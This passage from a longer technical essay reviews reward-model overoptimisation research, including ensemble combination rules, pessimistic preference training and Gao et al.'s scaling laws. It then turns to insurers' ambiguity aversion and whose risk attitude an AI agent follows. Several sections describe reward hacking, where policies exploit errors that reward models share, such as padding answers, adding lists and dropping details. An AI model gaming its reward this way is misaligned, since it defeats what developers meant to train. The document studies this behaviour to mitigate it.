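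Such a rule needs a lot of data to confirm small gains. In the simulations, the number of observations needed grew with the inverse square of the gain's size, so a gain half as large took about four times as many. With few observations, the strictest version of the rule could reject every change, including good ones.

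## Experiments with learned reward models

Developers of language models face the same kind of uncertainty about what people want, because the reward model they train against is only an estimate. Researchers have tested versions of the three rules in this setting, using several reward models as the candidates.

### Training against a reward model

A reward model reads a prompt and one answer and produces a score r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices between pairs of answers as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula:

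P(answer 2 beats answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₁ − r₂))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Only the difference in scores matters, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers use KL divergence (relative entropy) to measure how far either method moves the answers from the original model's. For best-of-n, the divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500. Reinforcement learning can move the answers much further, so developers usually subtract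 a penalty from the score that grows with the divergence.

### How overoptimisation shows up

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because asking people about every answer at every stage of training would cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

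The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at about 148 answers, has lost a fifth of its gain by 12,500, and would be back where it started at about 24 million.

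The optimizer's curse explains only part of this. If the reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, picking a higher-scoring answer would still bring higher true quality on average, though not as high as the score indicated. True quality falls only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something besides noise contributes.

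A larger language model did not make the problem worse. Models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the two reward models' scores. This is some evidence against the worry that more capable agents exploit errors more, although writing one answer to an instruction gives a model far fewer opportunities to exploit errors than a long task would.

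Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Its implicit score for an answer is the log of the ratio between the model's new and original probabilities for that answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits this kind of training.

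More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every answer is relevant, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 24%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise: K should grow with the logarithm of M, so a hundred times more data justifies only about 4.6 more units of divergence.

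The proof assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, which is too pessimistic for a neural network that generalises. The formula for the predicted growth still fitted experiments well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation in results with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

### Several reward models as a rough belief

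A single reward model's score doesn't show how far to trust it. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical data and settings, and their scores for the same answer about who created Superman varied widely.

If each member gets equal weight, a ten-member ensemble serves as a belief over ten candidate reward models. This belief is rough because the differences between members reflect random variation in training more than the range of things people might want, and most ensembles have fewer than ten members. With five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance.

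The worst-case rule can also go wrong because each member's scores have an arbitrary zero point. Suppose one member scores two answers at 1 and 2, while another scores them at 103 and 101. The minimum always comes from the first member, so the rule picks the second answer and the other member's scores have no effect. The Lavaland robot needed a reference point for a similar reason. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made members comparable by adding a training term that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

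### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first comparison of rules for combining such scores. They gave each answer the mean of five members' scores (the expectation rule with equal weights), the minimum (the worst-case rule), or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance (a stand-in for the tail-weighted rule). They took the minimum separately for each answer, which is the more pessimistic version of the worst-case rule, as it was for the squares in Lavaland.

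The experiments used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Because human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, the experiments included runs with clean labels and runs with 25% of the labels flipped. They tested both best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers and reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps.

In best-of-n with reward models of 44 million parameters, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved on the final gold score of a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean showed some overoptimisation with noisy labels and the two cautious rules showed none, but the final answers were about equally good under all three. Answers chosen with the mean beat those chosen with a single reward model 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2%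 for the variance penalty.

Caution mattered more in reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates in percent against single reward models, with noisy labels.

| Reward model size | Best-of-n: mean | Best-of-n: variance penalty | Reinforcement learning: mean | Reinforcement learning: variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

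With the smallest reward models, averaging their scores was hardly better than using a single model, while taking the minimum score won 57.9% of the time. With noisy labels, disagreement among the models grew about 2.5-fold during training when the language model optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that averaging helped little because it drew the language model toward answers that some of the reward models overrated.

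In reinforcement learning, both cautious rules needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to eliminate overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced final quality. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve quality at a given KL divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

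Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and turned each into five reward models using different random seeds. They then built some ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs, and others whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in the final stage of training. They scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences.

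The table shows the percentage of best-of-n answers that beat an ordinary answer when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. Each summary was chosen from 64 candidates and each dialogue answer from 32. The penalty here is one standard deviation instead of a multiple of the variance.

| Task and reward model size | Single | Mean | Mean minus deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 72.1 | **73.1** | 72.7 |
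| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | **90.0** | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | **75.2** | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | **81.6** | 79.7 | 79.2 |

The cautious rules performed better only for summaries with small reward models. For dialogue with the largest reward models, taking the minimum reward estimate lost about two-thirds of the ensemble's gain over a single model.

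In reinforcement learning, the choice of reward models in the ensemble mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. The next table gives the judge's scores for dialogue with the smallest reward models. Halving the KL penalty lets training optimise the learned reward harder.

| Ensemble and rule | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
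| Shared pretraining, mean minus deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every version lost quality under harder optimisation. The cautious rule raised the score of ensembles with shared pretraining by 0.2, while separate pretraining raised the score of the plain mean by almost 1.2. With separate pretraining, the cautious rule did worse than the mean. With the largest reward models, the two ended with similar scores and neither collapsed.

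These results don't really contradict those of Coste and colleagues. Their label noise was random, so it didn't reward any style of answer, and the errors it caused could easily differ between members. A cautious rule is good at catching such errors. But human preferences contain patterns that every member can learn and exaggerate. The language models in both studies were also tiny by current standards, so the ranking of the rules may not carry over to today's systems.

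### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the entropic risk measure contains all three rules. They apply it to the members' scores r for a single answer:

−c · log( average of exp(−r/c) )

Here c stands for −1/β in the earlier version of the formula, so a very large c gives the mean and a c close to zero gives the minimum. In between, the formula can be written as a series that begins

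mean − variance / (2c) + …

The later terms depend on features such as the skewness of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, these terms are zero, which leaves exactly the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2c).

The paper illustrates this with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect answer a high score while two flag it. If the eight give it 2 and the two give it −2, the mean is 1.2, the variance is 2.56 and the minimum is −2.

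| c | Entropic formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

A little caution is enough to reject the suspect answer. If all ten members score another answer at 1, the mean still selects the suspect answer, but the entropic formula selects the other one once c is below about 7.

When c is below 0.4, the variance penalty puts the suspect answer below −2, the lowest score any member gave it. The entropic formula can't do this, because it only shifts weight among the ten scores. The variance penalty treats the scores as a sample from a normal curve, which has no lowest value, so the amount it subtracts keeps growing as c shrinks. At c = 0.25, it ranks an answer that all ten members score at −3 above the suspect one, even though every member scores the suspect one higher. The standard-deviation principle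 in insurance has the same fault when it rejects a free chance of a gain.

A value below −2 could still make sense to a designer who thinks the ten members understate the range of possible rewards, which is plausible for a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, since a handful of scores gives a poor estimate of the later terms in the series. They set c equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty for simplicity. A designer has no general reason to make the two equal, since the KL coefficient controls how far the language model may move and c controls how much to distrust the reward models.

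Their paper also shows that the mathematics can recommend the opposite attitude. Another standard derivation treats high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal and averages over the uncertainty by Bayes' rule. It leads to the same formula with the signs reversed:

c · log( average of exp(r/c) )

For the suspect answer at c = 1, this gives 1.78 instead of −0.46. The designer has to decide beforehand whether disagreement should count for or against an answer.

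### Errors that every member shares

All these rules work only if at least one member of the ensemble gives a bad answer a low score. Eisenstein and colleagues found several flaws that every member rewarded, so the ensemble rewarded them too. After training for helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few details contains few errors.

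The ensemble members had learned weak but real patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and extrapolated them in the same direction far beyond the data. Ensembles tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data and to be too confident about cases far from it. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward those distant cases.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such errors limit an ensemble. Suppose J judges, which can be reward models or language models asked to give scores, each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is

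σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With four judges, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.55, the variance of their average is 0.66, compared with 0.25 if the judges were independent. At that correlation, four judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would leave a variance of 0.55. The example is realistic, because a panel of four real reward models in the paper also had an effective size of about 1.5.

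The expected disagreement among the judges, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

if they share the same zero point. In the example it is 0.34, so the two parts add up to σ². If the correlation rises to 0.9, the error left in the mean grows to 0.93 and the disagreement shrinks to 0.08. The judges look most reliable when their average is least reliable.

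More careful analysis of the scores can't fix this. A judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. If we add any amount h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, the scores stay the same, even if h varies from answer to answer. For example, if three judges all give an answer 3, its quality may be 3 with no error, or 1 with a shared error of 2. No calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish these two cases.

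No attitude toward disagreement among reward models therefore protects against an error they all share, as the ten-model example showed for the worst-case rule. If every model scores a padded answer at 3 and a better, plain one at 2, the mean, CVaR at any level, the minimum and the variance penalty all select the padded answer.

Searching through more candidates gives shared errors more chances to do damage. If the system picks the best of K answers, and the error in the judges' mean score has variance v, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by an expected amount of at most

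√(2 · v · log K)

apart from any offset that is the same for all the answers. The expected loss compared with picking the truly best candidate is at most twice this. The bound requires that very large errors be no more common than under a normal curve. With v at 0.66, the limit on the overstatement is 2.1 for 32 candidates, 3.0 for about 1,000 and 4.3 for about a million. The growth is slow, but it never stops, and the same limit covers a search that learns from earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved as the search proceeds. Reinforcement learning threatens exactly that condition.

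Afrin and Shihab compared several ways to combine five judges' scores for 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 school-level maths test problems. At least one candidate was correct for 44 of the problems. The mean score selected a correct solution for 12 problems, the minimum score and a penalty for disagreement each did so for 13, and the best single judge did so for 9. A difference of one problem is too small to show which rule is better, but the result is consistent with the idea that none of the rules could have prevented most of the errors. The solutions came from a very small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so the results might differ with a stronger one.

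Detecting an error that the ensemble's members share takes outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer or the judgement of a person who doesn't share the bias. The outside measure has its own errors, which look just like errors the members share. A researcher can tell the two kinds of error apart with two outside measures whose errors are independent, but that is hard to arrange for open-ended work. Two reward models from different families, used as outside measures, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

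The usual evaluations can miss shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they replaced their judge with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data.

The KL penalty discourages answers that the original language model would rarely have given, regardless of how high the reward models' scores are or how much they disagree. Cohen and Hutter's agent similarly avoids actions its mentor has never taken. The penalty can therefore limit the harm from an error that the reward models share, but it discourages unfamiliar good answers as much as unfamiliar bad ones.

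### Building caution into preference training

Recent methods put the caution into the training of the language model. Banerjee and colleagues make the KL penalty depend on how uncertain the reward is. For an answer y with estimated reward R and variance s², the language model maximises the average of

R − s² · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π is its new probability of giving the answer and π₀ is the original one. Moving toward an answer costs little where the reward models agree and a lot where they don't.

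In one illustration, a policy chooses among three options. The worst option has by far the noisiest estimate, so it often looks like the best. Ordinary training had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one, and the new method reduced this to 0.15%. In a simplified version of the problem, the method provably never raises this probability.

This may be weaker evidence for risk aversion than it looks, because much of the benefit could come from better estimates. The method in effect divides each estimated reward by its variance. An agent that shrinks its estimates toward a prior mean of zero does nearly the same when the noise is large compared with the spread of true rewards, and it can then maximize expected reward without any risk aversion.

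They also trained small and medium language models, up to Mistral-7B, with 80 runs of each method for every pairing of language model and reward source. The true reward consistently varied less from run to run with the new method, but they acknowledge that ordinary training may earn more when the reward estimates are accurate. Most of the tests were also easy for the method. A commercial language model gave a range for each answer's score, training used a random draw from that range as the reward, and the midpoint served as the "true" reward. The errors were therefore unbiased by construction, which rules out the shared errors that cause the most trouble.

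*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case rule to DPO. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains a separate version of the language model on each. After an adjustment that makes the versions comparable, PEPO weights every possible answer by the lowest probability any version gives it.

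Suppose three versions assign probabilities of 60%, 50% and 10% to answer X; 30%, 30% and 40% to answer Y; and 10%, 20% and 50% to answer Z. Ignoring the adjustment, PEPO takes each answer's lowest probability (10%, 30% and 10%) and rescales these to 20%, 60% and 20%. Averaging would make X the most likely answer, but PEPO favours Y, the only answer to which every version gives a probability of at least 30%.

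The system can't rescale the weights directly because it can't list every possible answer. Instead, it draws an answer from one version and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any version gives that answer, divided by the probability the chosen version gives it. In the example, it keeps half of its draws. When the versions have little in common, it needs many more draws, so disagreement increases computing time as well as reducing variety. A faster variant approximates this by rescaling one word fragment at a time.

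For problems with a finite number of prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues prove that the amount of data PEPO needs depends on how well the comparisons cover one good policy. Ordinary DPO needs coverage of every policy it might learn. Jin and colleagues proved the same advantage for pessimism with fixed data. In tests, PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and also performed well at 34 billion. The improvement may come from having several versions as well as from taking their minimum. The versions learn from different comparisons, but they all reflect the same annotators' habits.

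Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative initial training can lead to more reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, then continued training it against an ensemble of three reward models while tracking its accuracy on maths problems. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose with conservatism, from 31 to 43 to 146. They suggest that a very conservative model gives less varied answers and so exploits the reward models' errors faster during further training.

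The evidence for this is weak. Three results can be ordered in only six ways, so an increasing order has a one-in-six chance of arising by luck, and the reported significance below 5% is impossible. The paper states that more conservative training makes answers less varied, but a derivation in its appendix gives the opposite result, and the measured variety was almost the same at all three levels of conservatism. The more conservative models also had a stronger penalty in the later stage of training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of early caution from that of later caution.

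## Surveys of insurers, the public and language models

Insurers often have to set prices when their models give different loss estimates. Estimates of insured losses from a once-in-250-years hurricane in Florida have ranged from $54 billion to $151 billion (Dietz and Niehörster, 2020, *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*). Researchers can rarely find two real contracts that differ only in how well the odds are known, so most evidence on how insurers respond to such uncertainty comes from surveys about hypothetical contracts.

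### Actuaries pricing a warranty

For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) surveyed 469 North American actuaries with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each actuary advised an imaginary computer maker on the lowest price for a one-year warranty on a part that cost $100 to repair. The best estimate of the chance of a breakdown was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Experts agreed on this figure in half the versions, but in the others they disagreed and the actuaries were told not to be at all confident in it. Breakdowns were either independent or caused by a shared flaw that would affect every computer or none.

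The table gives the price per dollar of expected loss implied by the average answers.

| Breakdowns | Known probability | Uncertain probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $1.18 | $1.79 |
| Shared flaw | $1.67 | $2.78 |

Uncertainty about the odds raised the price by about half for independent breakdowns and by two-thirds for a shared flaw. Six actuaries refused to insure, and five of them faced a shared flaw with uncertain odds.

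The increase for a shared flaw is the clearer evidence of ambiguity aversion. If breakdowns are independent, uncertain odds make several losses at once more likely, so an insurer averse only to ordinary risk would also charge more. Suppose the chance of a breakdown is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The probability that two computers both break is then 5%, compared with 4% if the chance is known to be 20%. With a shared flaw, either all the computers break or none do, and the probability that they all break is 20% whether the odds are known or uncertain. An insurer that maximised expected utility would therefore charge the same price in both cases, however risk-averse it was.

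The actuaries' prices for a shared flaw are close to those a distortion function would give. When the odds were uncertain, they charged about 2.1 times the expected loss at a probability of 10%, 3.3 times at 1% and 4.3 times at 0.1%. A Wang transform with λ = 0.47 gives 2.1, 3.2 and 4.4. For known odds, a λ of about 0.2 fits. CVaR would fit less well because it multiplies all small probabilities by the same factor. In the ten-model example, a λ of 0.47 gives the tenth model a weight of 0.21, so an agent as cautious as these actuaries would choose C.

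That fit rests on only about 40 answers per probability and depends on how they are averaged. The median price for 100,000 computers with a 1% chance of a shared flaw was about $1.20 when the odds were known and $11 when they were uncertain. Even $11 is far below the $100 that a strict worst-case insurer would charge if it thought all of the computers could break down.

Seventy actuaries explained their reasoning on the questionnaire. They started from the expected loss but had no common method for deciding how much to add for caution. Twenty charged the expected loss itself, 30 calculated it and then gave a higher price without saying how they had reached it, 15 multiplied it by an explicit safety factor, and five used a formula based on the mean and variance. One actuary pricing a 35% chance of losing $100,000 multiplied the expected loss by 1.25 when the odds were uncertain and by 1.0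 when they were known. This is the expected-value principle from insurance mathematics, with an added percentage that depends on how well the actuary knows the odds.

### Underwriters and reinsurers

Underwriters decide whether to offer a policy and what to charge, while actuaries only recommend a price. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports a survey of underwriters with 171 completed questionnaires from 43 companies. The next table gives the average premiums for a 1% chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. In the versions with an uncertain loss, $1 million was only the best estimate.

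| Risk | Odds and loss known | Odds uncertain | Loss uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leaking chemical tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Uncertain odds raised the premium by 54% for the unnamed risk and the tank, but by 19% for the earthquake. Reinsurers, who insure other insurers against very large losses, gave similar answers in a separate survey, with increases of 26% to 69%. Only 9% responded, so those who did may not be typical.

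Reinsurers said in interviews that they would usually offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed about the probability, but tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that an important fact was missing. This is partly because a client who knows more than the insurer is most eager to buy when the price is too low. An agent choosing a route or writing software usually doesn't face a better-informed opponent, so it has less reason to refuse outright, except when someone may be trying to deceive it.

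Kunreuther and colleagues also warn that actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers may each add a margin for the same uncertainty without knowing that another has already done so. If three people in turn add 25%, the price almost doubles. They suggest that actuaries tell underwriters how much they added. An AI system could make the same mistake if its reward model, planner and guardrail each applied a penalty for disagreement between models.

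### One vague estimate or two conflicting ones

An agent can learn that it is uncertain from a wide range given by one model or from different answers given by several. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, compared these cases in a survey of 78 French actuaries. The actuaries charged more when the probability was uncertain, and more when estimates conflicted than when a single estimate was imprecise.

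In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues put similar questions to 80 US insurance professionals, about two-thirds of them actuaries. The professionals priced cover for houses at risk of fire, flood or hurricane, with a loss of $100,000 for each damaged house. The table shows the geometric mean of their one-year premiums.

| Estimates from two modelling firms | Average premium | Median premium |
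|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 |
| Both say between 0.5% and 2% | $1,596 | $1,500 |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 |

The average premium was 25% higher for a shared range and 30% higher for conflicting estimates than for an agreed estimate of 1%. Most of this increase could come from averaging. The mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that weighted both figures equally and had no aversion to uncertainty would also charge 25% more. Relative to an expected loss of $1,250, the average mark-up was 28% for the range, the same as when the odds were known, and 33% for the conflicting estimates.

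Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this and still found significant aversion to uncertainty. However, they used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250, which exaggerates the mark-up for uncertain odds. The medians do suggest aversion. The median insurer added nothing to the expected loss when the odds were known, 20% when the estimate was a range, and 54% when estimates conflicted. The evidence is therefore mixed, and weaker than in the warranty survey, where the actuaries had the same best estimate in both cases.

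The difference in premiums between a range and a conflict was also unclear. Across all hazards, the conflict raised the average premium by a further 4.5%, which could easily be chance. Premiums were higher under conflict for floods and hurricanes, though not significantly, and 8% lower for fires.

One proposed explanation is that experts seem less competent when they conflict. For fires, all 26 insurers who saw two matching estimates of 1% considered both firms competent, compared with 15 of the 25 who saw conflicting estimates. Yet fire was the only hazard for which conflict led to lower premiums than a shared range, so doubts about competence did not simply make insurers more cautious. Agreement can also be a poor sign of accuracy, as when reward models share most of their errors.

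### Capital as a reason for the mark-up

An insurer can have a good reason to charge for uncertain odds even if it only wants to maximise expected profit, because it has to hold enough capital to survive a bad year. Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, set the premium for a new contract at

expected loss + y · (extra capital)

where y is the yearly cost of capital. The insurer holds the smallest amount of capital x for which

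α · highest P(loss > x) + (1 − α) · lowest P(loss > x) ≤ θ

The highest and lowest probabilities are taken across all the insurer's models, and θ is the highest chance of ruin it will tolerate. If α is 1, the insurer has to meet this limit under its most pessimistic model. If the models are spread symmetrically around a central one, an insurer with an α of 0.5 is neutral toward ambiguity.

Suppose an insurer has two hurricane models, and under both a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely. To keep its chance of ruin at one in 200, the insurer needs $100 million under the first model and $200 million under the second. It holds $158 million if α is 0.5 and $200 million if α is 1. If capital costs 10% a year, using an α of 1 instead of 0.5 adds about $4.2 million to the premiums it charges each year.

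Many insurers instead blend their models into one. Some average the probabilities that the models give for each loss, which in this example also leads to $158 million of capital. Others average the losses that the models give for each probability, which leads to $150 million and corresponds to an α of about 0.42. Dietz and Niehörster applied the theory to property in Florida and Dominica, and found that blending can imply little aversion to ambiguity, or even a preference for it. An insurer can therefore become less cautious just by choosing a different way to combine its models.

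Under this theory, disagreement between models affects only the capital, not the estimate of the expected loss. This resembles Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, which applies caution only to the probability of harm. The theory also implies that an insurer's mark-up doesn't directly measure how much caution an agent needs. The mark-up depends on the cost of capital and the insurer's existing contracts, and an agent that can't be ruined has no comparable reason to add one.

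Insurers' caution has other causes. Kunreuther and colleagues mention that managers may set higher prices than their firm's owners would like, because managers can suffer badly if the firm fails and can't spread this risk as the owners can. An uncertain price is also harder to justify to colleagues. An AI agent has no career to protect, and its developer would have no reason to build in this extra caution.

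Competition gives insurers a reason for their mark-up that does apply to agents. When several insurers estimate the same uncertain risk, the one with the lowest estimate tends to offer the lowest price and win the business, so an insurer wins most often when it has underestimated the risk. This is the winner's curse, and it resembles the optimizer's curse that affects an agent choosing among many plans. Part of an insurer's mark-up may therefore correct a predictable error rather than reflect a dislike of uncertainty. An agent that already shrinks its estimates has made a similar correction and shouldn't add the whole mark-up.

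Too little caution has also ruined insurers. Several failed after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, mainly because they had relied on loss data from the previous two decades. Dietz and Niehörster note that intense Atlantic hurricanes averaged 1.5 a year from 1971 to 1991, compared with 2.2 over the longer period from 1944. Values and insurers' exposure were also changing. Agreement among models fitted only to the quiet years would therefore not have shown that they were right.

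### How supervisors limit the risk of ruin

Financial supervisors also must decide how bad a case firms should prepare for. The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to limit its chance of ruin over one year to 0.5% (Walker and Dietz, 2012, *Ambiguity and insurance*), which is a value-at-risk standard at 99.5%. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses expected shortfall at 97.5% for market risk in banks' own models. This is CVaR at 0.025 in the notation used for the agent's belief.

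Both standards require firms to hold enough capital for severe losses, but not for the worst imaginable case. If losses follow a normal curve, Solvency II requires enough capital for a loss about 2.6 standard deviations worse than average. The Basel measure, which also reflects the size of losses in the tail, corresponds to a loss about 2.3 standard deviations worse than average.

Both standards mainly limit the chance of ruin as calculated by a firm's model, although Solvency II also requires the models to be robust. Walker and Dietz proposed a stricter rule, that an insurer meet the ruin limit whichever of its models is correct. They left open whether it would be rational for a company to follow it.

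The levels that supervisors chose also reflect what happens after a failure. If 200 insurers each had a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin, an average of one would fail each year, and other insurers or a public fund could take over its obligations. An agent with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe would have a 39% chance of causing one within a century. Developers can borrow the idea of limiting the probability of extreme losses from finance, but they need a much lower limit for irreversible harm.

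### How the public responds to uncertain odds

Surveys of the public are less consistent than surveys of insurers. In experiments Hogarth and Kunreuther published in 1989, participants acting as buyers and those acting as insurers were both averse to uncertain odds when a loss was unlikely. The aversion weakened as the loss became more likely, and at high probabilities buyers preferred uncertain odds.

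A psychological model by Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth explains this pattern. People start from a best estimate and then imagine how far the true probability could lie from it. If the estimated chance of a loss is 1%, the true chance can be much higher but hardly any lower, so uncertainty makes the situation look worse. If the estimate is 90%, there is more room below it, so uncertainty makes the situation look better. For an unlikely gain, the same reasoning would make uncertain odds attractive. Later research reviewed by Cabantous and colleagues confirms that attitudes to uncertainty depend on both the size of the probability and whether people face a gain or a loss.

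None of the three rules matches this pattern. The expectation rule is neutral toward uncertain odds at every probability, and the worst-case and tail-weighted rules never favor them. An agent that copied people closely would need a different rule, one that favors poorly understood actions when failure seems likely. That could be reasonable for someone with nothing left to lose, but it is dangerous in an agent that can still make things worse for other people.

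Real insurance decisions can differ from laboratory choices as well. *The Effects of Statistical Information on Risk and Ambiguity Attitudes* reports individual interviews with a representative sample of 476 members of the public about an insurance decision. The respondents were ambiguity-seeking overall and showed no risk aversion for losses. A designer therefore can't justify making an agent averse to uncertainty simply by saying that most people are.

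### Whose attitude an agent should follow

An agent acts for a user, but the results may also affect its developer and other people. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) consider whose attitude to risk should guide the agent. Their report is a project of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI.

They describe two ways to design an agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits that attitude. Similarly, a personal assistant mostly follows the client's wishes, whereas a lawyer must also obey professional rules that the client can't change.

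In their example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as highly as dinner at a mediocre one. They agree that they have about a 50% chance of getting into the popular restaurant and are certain to get a table at the mediocre one. Nate chooses the popular restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one. An assistant that used the expectation rule would make the right choice for Nate but the wrong one for Kate.

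Many people have preferences like Kate's. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function for money fits both preferences.

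A distortion function can fit both choices. If a person values each gamble at the average of its lowest payoff in three draws, the certain $1 million beats the first gamble, which is worth about $974,000. The 10% chance of $5 million, worth $5,000, also beats the 11% chance of $1 million, worth about $1,300. A tail-weighted proxy agent could therefore make both choices as its user would. It is less clear whether it should, because the user might change one of the choices after noticing that they conflict with expected utility.

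Giving all users the same default risk attitude has advantages when the agent's actions can affect other people, because a user who enjoys risk may be entitled to gamble with a dinner reservation but not with somebody else's safety. A reckless agent can also expose its developer to legal claims and damage the developer's reputation.

I think the case for a common default is even stronger for errors in the world model. Users can judge how much bad luck they would accept, but they usually don't know how reliable the agent's model is. Many copies of an agent may also share the same error, so the total harm can be much larger than any individual user would consider. It would be sensible to let users choose their attitude to luck within limits and have the developer set a minimum level of caution about model error.

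### Why a user's attitude is hard to measure

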